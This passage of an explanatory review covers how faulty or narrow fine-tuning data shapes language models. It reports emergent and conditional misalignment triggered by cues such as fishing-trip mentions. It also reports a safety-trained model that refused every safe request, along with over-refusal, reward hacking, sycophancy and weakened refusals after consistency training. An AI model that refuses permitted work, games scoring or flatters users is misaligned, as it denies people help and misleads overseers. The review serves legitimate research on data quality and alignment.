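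Most demonstrations in instruction datasets are sound, so a mix of good and bad answers is more realistic than a dataset in which every answer is wrong. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

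They call this conditional misalignment. It also appeared when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. *ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern after mixing bad advice on security, law and medicine with generic benign data.

| Faulty data in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, prompt resembles the faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
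| 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Bad security advice | 1.9–5.6% | 18.9% |
| Bad legal advice | 1.9–5.6% | 41.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 1.9–5.6% | 58.2% |

For code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For the three kinds of advice, one sentence mentioning the subject was enough.

The first two rows also show that the 75% threshold for code means little on its own. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with conversations about other things. A model can easily tell programming requests from other conversations, so it can learn to behave badly only on those requests. This is harder to learn when secure and insecure answers follow similar requests.

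Training on sound data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the GPT-4o model previously fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, and almost never without it.

Mixing in other data does not always remove misalignment, even on the standard test. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data reduced misalignment slightly at best. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement between studies to the test, because lengthening the questions substantially changes the measured rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different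 ways. They also warn that a single score may count lost ability as misalignment. Percentages from these studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Do annotation mistakes look like this?

Most annotation errors probably do not change a model's wider behaviour. In nearly all these datasets, someone instructed a model to give wrong answers, and every answer in the faulty part was wrong. A single slip, such as an annotator typing "80 tablets" by mistake, gives a model no pattern to learn. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that misalignment appears more readily when the model has learned the faulty behaviour reliably. Random slips scattered among correct answers make that difficult.

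Annotators also tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where the model may be unsure too. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, such errors cause less conflict than false answers to easy questions. Training on their mildest errors, which are closest to a real slip in a maths solution, produced only 4% misaligned answers even though every answer in the dataset was wrong. Wang and colleagues' results with low-quality human maths answers suggest the same, within the limits of that experiment.

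The opposing argument rests on repeated errors. The faulty drug-table template, for example, gives false daily limits even for common drugs that the model has already learned about. Nobody intended any harm, but the training data contains a long run of confident answers that the model rates as false, the pattern that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found most damaging. The fish recipes have the same structure, because the subject of the question predicts the error.

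High error rates also occur without sabotage. In *Self-Instruct*, a reviewer judged only 58% of the sampled outputs correct, so the share of wrong outputs was above the 25% at which Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in health advice. A weak model produced those outputs, and many of the wrong ones were probably clumsy or incomplete rather than clearly false. But the subtly wrong health answers looked like competent advice, and contributors who fill a quota with plausible guesses could produce similar errors.

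Random slips at ordinary rates are therefore unlikely to make a model malicious, though faults that cover a whole task are more likely to. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question. It would involve training one model on real annotators' answers at their natural error rate and another on the same answers after correction, with similar wording and length, then testing both with prompts that resemble the faulty examples. A developer who discovers a broken drug template can already run that kind of test by asking the trained model unrelated questions in the template's format.

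## Evidence on contradictory demonstrations and refusals

Unlike a wrong drug dose, which is wrong under any policy, a refusal is right or wrong depending on what the developer wants the model to do. Annotators who have only a vague idea of the policy can therefore write responses that are each defensible but inconsistent with one another. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened at OpenAI.

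### Ratings that taught a model to refuse everything

In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators ranked responses to users who had brought up self-harm. Where the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own habits. Some preferred responses with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

For their main experiments, the researchers wrote a detailed policy. Under this policy, the model should briefly refuse some requests, such as one for malware, and decline others with sympathy, such as one for methods of suicide. It should answer safe requests, including those that only sound dangerous. Annotators who had spent several months on similar work sampled four responses to each request, rated them from 1 to 7, and copied or wrote an ideal response. The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to guide reinforcement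 learning.

The first model trained this way had a perfect safety score, but it refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators were told to collect varied responses, but not how often to include a refusal of a safe request, which they would rate low. Only a third of the safe requests came with such a refusal. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

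In the case Mu and colleagues describe, the problem was comparisons that nobody had made, so an auditor who checked the ratings one at a time would have found nothing to correct. They don't report that any individual rating was wrong.

This first failure came from the ratings. The annotators' ideal responses, which were used as demonstrations and made up about 3% of the SFT data, also made the model more cautious, though by less. The evidence is an appendix table for a smaller model, in which two column headings appear to be swapped. With the headings switched to match the text, the table shows the model answering 97% of safe requests after SFT on ordinary helpful conversations, and 89% when the SFT data included the human safety demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then lowered the figure to 75%, even with corrected ratings.

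A set of demonstrations can have the same gap if it contains many refusals of dangerous requests and few answers to safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. SFT also gives the developer no way to mark a refusal as bad, so the only remedy is to add demonstrations that answer these safe requests.

To correct the ratings, the team replaced one weaker response to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then compared three large models on 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. Team members judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them.

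| Training | Safe requests answered | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety data, after correction | 84.7% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Even after the correction, the model trained on human safety data refused more than one safe request in seven. In one published example, it wouldn't discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

### Scoring responses by rule

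Rule-based rewards, the method in the last row, split the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or declines to help. A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each statement is true. For each type of request, the policy determines which combinations of statements are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. During reinforcement learning, the response $y$ to a request $x$ earns

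$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the ordinary reward model's score, $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. (A few of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities for whole combinations.)

Suppose a user asks for the daily paracetamol limit, and the reward model scores a helpful answer 2.1 and a refusal 2.0. The statement "answers the request" has a weight of 2, and "declines to help" has a weight of −3. If the grader gives these statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02 for the helpful answer, its total is 2.1 + 1.90 − 0.06 = 3.94. For the refusal, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.98, so its total is 2.0 + 0.06 − 2.94 = −0.88. The statements increase the difference between the two scores from 0.1 to 4.82.

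The researchers don't choose the weights by hand. They have a model write four responses of known quality to each request, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They then fit the weights to minimise the average of

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\bigr)$$

over pairs of responses, which is zero only when the better response leads by at least one point. There are about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

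The rules apply to whatever the model writes during training. If it refuses a safe request, it loses points whether or not an annotator ever rated a similar refusal. The rules also discourage the hotline habit by favouring sympathetic refusals that don't list specific resources.

The method depends on a good grader. The largest grader Mu and colleagues tried judged 94% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest only 44%. The team needed just 518 human-labeled responses to tune the grader's instructions. But the grader's mistakes are likely to be systematic. The team's automated tests used the same rules as the training and could share its errors, so the human evaluation is better evidence. The comparison with human data also doesn't isolate the effect of using rules instead of ratings, because the rule-trained model also learned from model-written demonstrations. When the team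 left those demonstrations out, the model refused more safe requests.

### Conflicting examples in supervised fine-tuning

Someone has to search for contradictions between demonstrations, because demonstrations usually arrive one at a time, whereas raters see several responses to the same request. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, started from examples that a model still got wrong after training on them. They turned each demonstration into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the correct option, and had the trained model answer it five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in less than 20% of attempts, meaning in none of the five. Across ten datasets, 15.3% of examples were unlearned on average.

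The researchers then sorted unlearned examples by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacked the necessary knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training data displaced the example | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |
| The dataset had a wrong answer or several incompatible ones | 14.1% |
| The response contradicted what the model already believed | 13.2% |

The shares add up to only 78%, with no explanation for the rest. If they are shares of the unlearned examples, wrong and incompatible answers together account for about 2% of all the training data.

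That could undercount the contradictions, because the test rarely detects an even split. A model that has learned to give each of two conflicting answers half the time would miss the listed answer in all five attempts only about 3% of the time.

To find conflicts, Xue and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar each pair of examples was, and GPT-4 to judge whether the responses in similar pairs were correct. They deleted the wrong ones. If both were correct but incompatible, they kept both and put them in different batches. (A batch is the group of examples that training uses for one update of the model.) They tested the two steps separately and together on question-answering data:

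| Model | No treatment | Deletion only | Separation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 84.5% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 81.8% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 83.6% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 86.5% |

The gains are similar for all four models, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers did not delete or regroup the same number of randomly chosen examples as a control, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from finding real conflicts.

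Separating examples into different batches also seems unlikely to resolve a true contradiction. If two examples give opposite answers to the same question, their effects on the model cancel within one batch, and in separate batches the second update largely undoes the first. Separation is more likely to help with pairs that only look contradictory, such as dose questions about a 45 kg person and an 80 kg person, where the model has a real difference to learn.

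Their data consisted mostly of factual questions with short answers, which GPT-4 can often check. Refusals are harder to check because a judge without the policy may accept both an answer and a refusal. Both then stay in the dataset, and the model learns the mixture. The similarity search is still useful because it finds such pairs, and someone who knows the policy can then decide whether they conflict or show a disagreement worth keeping.

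### Refusals and reasoning scores

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Poison of Alignment* that refusals in the training data also make a model worse at reasoning. They combined conversations from their own chatbot app with a public dataset and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. They then removed the refusals and similar evasive answers, about a third of the data, and fine-tuned the model again.

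| Test | Before fine-tuning | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval, programming | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The model trained without refusals scored higher on all four tests than the one trained with them. Bekbayev and colleagues report gains of 4% to 33%, but the 33% gain is on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and amounts to 20 correct solutions instead of 15. Both fine-tuned models scored lower than the original model on HumanEval and DROP, so something else in the data or training also lowered scores.

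The two datasets also differed in size, and the team didn't test a version with a random third of the examples removed. They mention that many of the refused requests were appropriate. A model trained on such refusals may decline some test questions and score nothing on them, even if it could have solved them. In that case, the experiment measured over-refusal more than reasoning.

Later results from Mu and colleagues don't show the same loss. Their model scored 75.9% on MMLU without safety data and 75.6% with the human safety data. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it scored 38.5% without the safety data and 39.8% with it. Both differences are within the margin of error. The setup differed from the 2023 experiment in that safety examples made up 3% of the SFT data rather than a third, the model was much larger, and reinforcement learning followed. Still, the results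 show that a model can learn to refuse without a measurable loss on these tests. The 2023 result is therefore a reason to check a dataset for needless refusals, but it doesn't justify removing every refusal.

### Correct examples that mislead in another setting

A dataset with no contradictions can still teach a model the wrong behaviour if no example shows when what it learned doesn't apply. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on advice that was right in one setting, then asked them about another setting where the same advice would be wrong. For example, telling scientists to keep their research data is sensible because it lets others reproduce the results, but the same advice about an app's user data could violate people's privacy.

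The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 test questions for each of three subjects. A second model screened the demonstrations and removed those it flagged as misaligned, generally under 1%. The researchers then fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had a model grade the answers. The ranges below cover the four fine-tuned models.

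| Demonstrations | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex, as in breeding | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data and code | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

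The change was narrow, unlike emergent misalignment. No model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment. A developer who relied on that test would have missed the discriminatory answers that a model gave to up to half of the questions about gender.

General safety data didn't reliably help either. In the privacy experiment, the rate of misaligned answers stayed high even after Bakman and colleagues mixed in 4,000 safe answers on other subjects, four times the size of the original dataset. As few as 50 correct answers about privacy returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning, but it is hard for a developer to know in advance which examples to write.

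The researchers traced the effect to similarities in how the models represent the two kinds of question. Before fine-tuning, a question about research data and one about app users produced similar internal activity, so training on the first also changed how the models handled the second. Reducing that similarity during training substantially lowered misalignment in most cases, but the models also learned the demonstrations somewhat less well, which may account for part of the improvement.

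These rates show what can happen but don't establish what is typical. The test questions were designed to resemble the demonstrations in wording and structure, and rewording the questions lowered the rates without removing the effect. Each model also trained on a thousand examples of one habit with nothing to counteract it, whereas instruction datasets usually mix many subjects.

In a further experiment, the researchers picked out 391 demonstrations from Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, that choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. They trained models on these and then asked them similar questions about people, such as which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, with older, disabled and immigrant applicants among the options. These models gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random demonstrations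 from Dolly. So the effect doesn't require specially written data, but the experiment isolated one kind of example and didn't show that the effect occurs when a model trains on all of Dolly.

### Consistently wrong

Making a model more consistent helps only if its usual behaviour is right. OpenAI's first model, for example, was perfectly consistent on safe requests because it refused them all. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using methods that train a model to give consistent answers, mostly without human labels. One method asks the model each question in three formats and keeps its answer to the plain format as a training example only if its answer in at least one other format matches. Another takes the model's answer to a neutral question and trains it to give the same answer when the question contains a leading remark.

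The researchers applied seven such methods to 108 open models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. One fault was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which they produced using only correct demonstrations. In each demonstration, a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. After this training, models also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. As in the context-confusion experiments, missing examples caused the fault, in this case examples of a model correcting a user who was wrong.

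The last two columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, for the two methods with the largest effects.

| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
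| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it made sycophancy worse in most runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the effect depends on how stable each fault is across attempts. Reward hacking took many forms, so different attempts at a task were often inconsistent with each other. The sycophantic answers nearly all followed one pattern of praise and confirmation, so rewarding agreement between answers did not discourage them.

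However, agreement may not have caused the improvements. Training models on one of their own answers per question, without selecting for agreement, reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in a similar share of runs. It didn't increase sycophancy, which suggests that selecting or revising answers for consistency did cause the increase in sycophancy.

The harm also depended on the starting model. For Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained versions but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. Developers therefore face the most risk when they apply these methods before other post-training. Consistency training also weakened refusals. On a separate test with harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

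Cleaning a dataset carries the same risk. Suppose the policy is to answer questions about medicines, but 60% of the demonstrations decline. A developer who rewrites the other 40% to match will make the demonstrations consistent, but all of them will violate the policy.

### When the policy changes

A correct demonstration can become wrong when the developer changes what the model should do. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision changes some default behaviours, adds guidance on using context and drops much of the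 detailed guidance on style.

These changes would affect old demonstrations differently, and some would not affect them at all. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" in the document instead of "the assistant", but this doesn't make any past response wrong.

Dropping a style rule doesn't make old responses wrong either. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, describes default formatting guidance that includes neat bullet points. If a model is trained on demonstrations that follow such guidance, it will keep producing bullet points after the guidance is dropped, unless other training changes this.

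New rules can make old responses inadequate. The section on context covers how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person wants. A demonstration that ignores a preference the user mentioned earlier may pass under the old guidance but fail under the new. A reviewer who sees only the last question and its answer can't detect this failure.

A correct refusal can become wrong when a developer changes who may override a rule. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares two versions of the spec and finds that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the level that only OpenAI sets to one that users can override. Any old demonstration in which the model refuses to let a user waive that principle now teaches the wrong response. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions the view that it makes no practical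 difference, given what users could already do.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall. If so, a random sample of demonstrations written for the old version would contain few that don't fit the new one. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about hard cases. Annotators working from such examples would have to rely on their own habits in hard cases, where those habits differ.

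Models take time to reflect a new policy. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article citing Reuters, reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods. Old demonstrations are only one possible reason for the delay.

Adding new demonstrations is a slow way to correct old ones. Suppose a dataset has 200 demonstrations that refuse questions about doses, and the developer decides that the model should answer them. If annotators add 100 answers without removing the refusals, two-thirds of the examples are still refusals. Even 201 answers may not be enough if the refusals all begin with "Sorry" and the answers begin in different ways. If the answers are split equally among three openings, annotators need to add more than 600 before any of those openings is more common than "Sorry". Rewriting the 200 refusals as answers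 would be less work and would remove the contradiction.

In the OpenAI experiments, a chatbot trained with a reward model based on outdated safety data refused many safe requests. Adding rule-based rewards reduced those refusals by 10% and improved safety. Mu and colleagues point out that a corrected rule immediately applies to every response the model produces, while people may have to discard or redo old ratings. Developers may also have to discard or redo old demonstrations, but if they record which version of the guidelines each one followed, they can at least find the ones to recheck when a rule changes.

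## Trials of finding and removing bad examples

Nobody can read a million demonstrations closely, so developers use automatic methods to choose which ones to inspect, rewrite or drop. These methods find isolated errors much more easily than errors that many examples share. Most trials overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

### Ranking responses by how predictable they are

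Because models tend to memorise individual mistakes late, training can itself serve as an error detector. For a while, the model gives a low probability to a response that clashes with the rest. Weber-Genzel and colleagues record the probability $p_{e,l}$ that the model gives to token $l$ of a response in epoch $e$. They average it over the response's $L$ tokens and the $E$ epochs of training:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{E\,L}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{e,l}$$

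A reviewer then reads the responses with the lowest averages first.

Suppose training lasts two epochs. The model gives the three tokens of "Eight tablets." probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90 in the first epoch and 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 in the second. The epoch averages are 0.73 and 0.85, so the response scores 0.79. If the annotator had typed "Eighty tablets.", the first token might get only 0.001 in the first epoch and 0.01 in the second, with the other two tokens unchanged. The epoch averages would be 0.57 and 0.62, for a score of 0.59, and the reviewer would see this response before the correct one.

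The table adds a correct answer about an adult who weighs 45 kg and a response from the faulty template that gives a drug's maximum single dose as its daily limit.

| Response | Fault | First epoch | Second epoch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly fewer." | None, but few examples are like it | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| "Eighty tablets." | Typing slip | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| "Eight tablets." | None | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
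| "1000 mg." | Template error, repeated for every drug | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The score measures how unusual a response is, and unusual responses are only sometimes wrong. The reviewer reads the rare correct answer first and might delete it. The template's answer comes last because training on hundreds of similar examples has made the model assign it a high probability.

Another problem is that averaging token probabilities can hide a single error in a long response. If 59 tokens of a paragraph average 0.85 and one wrong figure gets 0.01, the score is still 0.84. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried scoring each response by its least likely token, which should expose a single wrong figure. But one unusual word in a good answer also lowers this score, and with three of their four model sizes it did about as well as a random order.

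### Planted errors and natural ones

Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the scores using average precision. For each faulty example, they calculated what share of the ranking, down to and including that example, was faulty, then averaged those shares. If the faulty examples in a list of four are first and third, average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. A random order scores about the same as the share of faulty examples in the list.

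They trained T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Average probability gave the best result on each dataset:

| Dataset | Errors | Random order | Best model size | 220 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Planted | 50.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Natural | 34.9% | 48.1% | 42.4% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 45.1% | 55.4% | 51.9% |

The best score beat chance by over 34 points on planted errors, but by only 13 and 10 points on natural ones. Even those figures overstate what a developer with a new dataset could expect, because the researchers knew which examples were faulty and could pick the best model size afterwards. With the 220-million-parameter model, the size they recommend starting with, the score beat chance by only about 7 points on each dataset with natural errors. The smallest model did worse than chance on Super-NaturalInstructions.

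The test sets also had errors in a third to a half of their examples, so a reviewer would find many even in random order. At a 5% noise rate, they would see 19 good examples for every bad one in random order, and a modest improvement on that would still mean reading mostly good responses.

Averaging over epochs helped a little. Using only the last epoch lowered the best scores by 1.2 to 3.9 points, as expected if the model had memorised some errors by then.

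Ranking whole tasks worked better than ranking single examples. Template faults cluster by task, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked each task in Super-NaturalInstructions by the median score of its examples, and average precision rose from 48% to 69%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 69% comes from a different score, perplexity, and they don't report the average precision of a random order of tasks. Still, ranking by task suits the way people repair such datasets, since someone who finds one faulty template can correct all its examples at once.

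### Asking a model that never saw the labels

Some models learn wrong labels too quickly for this kind of detection to work. In *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to sort texts by topic with 20% of the labels wrong. BERT was about as confident on the mislabelled texts as on the others, so they asked a large language model that had not been trained on the labels to classify every text.

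When this outside judge agreed with a label, the label was right over 99% of the time. Disagreement was much weaker evidence that a label was wrong, because the judge itself was right on only 75% of one dataset and 81% of the other. In the first dataset, about 80 of every 100 labels were correct. A judge that errs a quarter of the time would dispute about 20 of those, along with nearly all of the 20 wrong labels. A developer who deleted every disputed label would therefore lose about as many good examples as bad ones.

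Wang and colleagues kept the disputed examples and combined the judge's confidence with BERT's to decide how far to trust each label. When 40% of the labels had been swapped for those of similar topics, this method raised accuracy from 59.7% to 82.0%. On three datasets with real errors, it raised accuracy by only three to five points.

### Small datasets and the quality-versus-quantity dispute

Two projects from 2023 popularised the idea that a small set of good demonstrations beats a large one of mixed quality. LIMA used a set of 1,000 chosen demonstrations, with long, expert answers from question-and-answer forums. It proposed that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. AlpaGasus used a model to grade Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations and kept about 9,000. A model trained on those did better than one trained on all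 52,000.

Neither result isolates the effect of removing wrong answers. A grader that gives higher scores to thorough responses also changes the dataset's average response length, style and mix of subjects. If the number of epochs stays the same, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, so the model has less time to memorise anything. A fairer test would compare the chosen 9,000 examples with another 9,000 that have the same lengths and subjects but the original error rate.

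The length of training answers alone can greatly affect how often a model invents things. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that models trained on longer responses write longer responses, even when they don't know enough to fill them. They had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers, then trained one Llama 2 7B model on the original answers and another on the shortened ones. Four evaluators compared the two models' answers. In about half the comparisons, only the model trained on the original answers had invented something.

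That figure probably overstates the benefit of short answers. None of the evaluators' five categories covered the reverse case, in which only the output of the model trained on short answers contains a fabrication. Yet one of the published examples is such a case. That model's output had Apollo 13 crashing into the water and leaving its crew paralysed, while the other model's output correctly gave an oxygen tank as the cause of the accident.

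### Filtering compared with lighter fine-tuning

Ghosh and colleagues also asked whether filtering is the best way to avoid the harm. They trained Llama 2 7B on all of Alpaca with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They also trained it on the AlpaGasus subset with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. GPT-4 then graded the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement.

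Filtering helped, since the AlpaGasus model beat the model fully fine-tuned on all of Alpaca. But the LoRA model, trained on the unfiltered data, beat both on every quality and type of task. Adding filtering or similar improvements to LoRA raised its scores only slightly.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to what each method changes. With LoRA, the model mostly learns how to begin its sentences and takes the rest from pretraining. With full fine-tuning, it also copies phrases from the training data into answers where they don't belong. One fully fine-tuned model, asked what causes the northern lights, described where and when to see them, because its training data contained a question about the best place to view them. Evaluators traced 87% of the false or unhelpful phrases they examined to the training data after full fine-tuning, and about 14% after LoRA.

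The northern lights answer in the training data was a good response to its own question, so no error filter would have removed it. This example is the strongest part of the paper's case against relying on filters. The comparison of overall scores is weaker evidence because it relies on one model as grader and on a small model from 2023.

Wrong answers can do harm even with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. In *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), training on data with 30% wrong answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 65.3% to 59.5%.

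### Rewriting suspect answers

Deleting a bad example also discards its instruction, which may be useful. RobustFT tries to rewrite the answer instead. The model answers each question twice, first directly and then after several rounds of reasoning and checking that reasoning. RobustFT keeps the label if both answers are consistent with it.

For each remaining question, the method shows the model the most similar examples with reliable labels, three by default, and has it answer again. It then combines this new answer with the reasoned one to produce a replacement label, and keeps only the half of the replacements on which the model was most confident.

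The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% wrong answers.

| Test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 65.3 | 59.5 | 68.2 |
| ARC, school science | 82.7 | 70.7 | 84.9 |
| PubMedQA, medical research | 72.0 | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 87.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
| FPB, tone of financial news | 75.5 | 79.7 | 84.4 |

Luo and colleagues report a 14.6% improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU, which is a relative figure equal to 8.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 5.8 points, so most of the gain comes from avoiding that damage, which a developer could also do by not fine-tuning at all. The improvement over the model before fine-tuning is 2.9 points.

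Choosing which labels to trust seems to matter more than the rewriting. Without the first check, the MMLU score fell back to 65.3%, the model's starting score. Without the final selection by confidence, it was 65.7%. Leaving out the step that combines the two answers lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

In the RobustFT paper's published results, a simple method in which the model selected its own training examples did better than ordinary fine-tuning in nine of 15 comparisons and tied in one. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models can't spot wrong labels unaided, which is based on the claim that the simple method did worse. RobustFT isn't always the best method. On the financial test, a model trained only on its own answers scored 82.8, while RobustFT scored 80.5 with half the labels wrong and 76.2 with 70% wrong.

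The method works best on subjects the model already answers accurately. If a label correctly gives the maximum dose of a rare drug that was missing from the model's training data, the model's own answers will differ from the label, and the method may replace it with a wrong answer. If the model makes the same mistake as an annotator, all three answers match and the error stays.

### Leaving out part of a response

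A response can be mostly good, so some methods select tokens instead of whole examples. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, compare two versions of a model, the base version and a reference version that has already had some fine-tuning. Each token's score is the improvement in its log-probability:

$$s_l = \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{l-1}) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

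If the base model gives "Eight" a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.8, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If "tablets" goes from 0.80 to 0.85, its score is only 0.06. The training loss then includes only the 60% of tokens with the highest scores across the dataset.

One version of the method keeps the reference model fixed, and the other updates it after each batch of cleaned data. The results are averages over seven benchmarks after training on 50,000 demonstrations.

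| Model | All tokens | Random 60% | Best 60%, fixed reference | Best 60%, updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

Training on a random 60% of the tokens, a control that many curation studies lack, made the models slightly worse, so the gains came from the choice of tokens and not just from training on fewer of them. The headline gain of 6.3% is again relative, and amounts to 3.1 points on the smallest model. Two of the seven benchmarks account for two-thirds of the gain.

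These results are only weak evidence about wrong answers, though, because Pang and colleagues mostly use "noise" to mean stock phrases that teach the model nothing new. A wrong figure can easily score higher than a harmless phrase. If the faulty drug template has raised the probability of "1000" from 0.1 to 0.9 in the reference model, that token scores 2.2 and stays in the training data.

### Different filters for different errors

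A filter that suits one kind of error can do harm when applied to another. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained small models to mark names using a large model's labels, and tested filters that work during training. When the small model's prediction disagrees with a label, a threshold on the model's confidence decides whether that word counts towards the loss. One filter used a single threshold for every disagreement. Another dealt only with names the large model might have missed, and a third only with words it might have wrongly marked or put in the wrong category.

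The scores are F1 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, averaged over three sets of labels for each dataset.

| Dataset | No filter | One filter for all errors | Missed names only | Best filter for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
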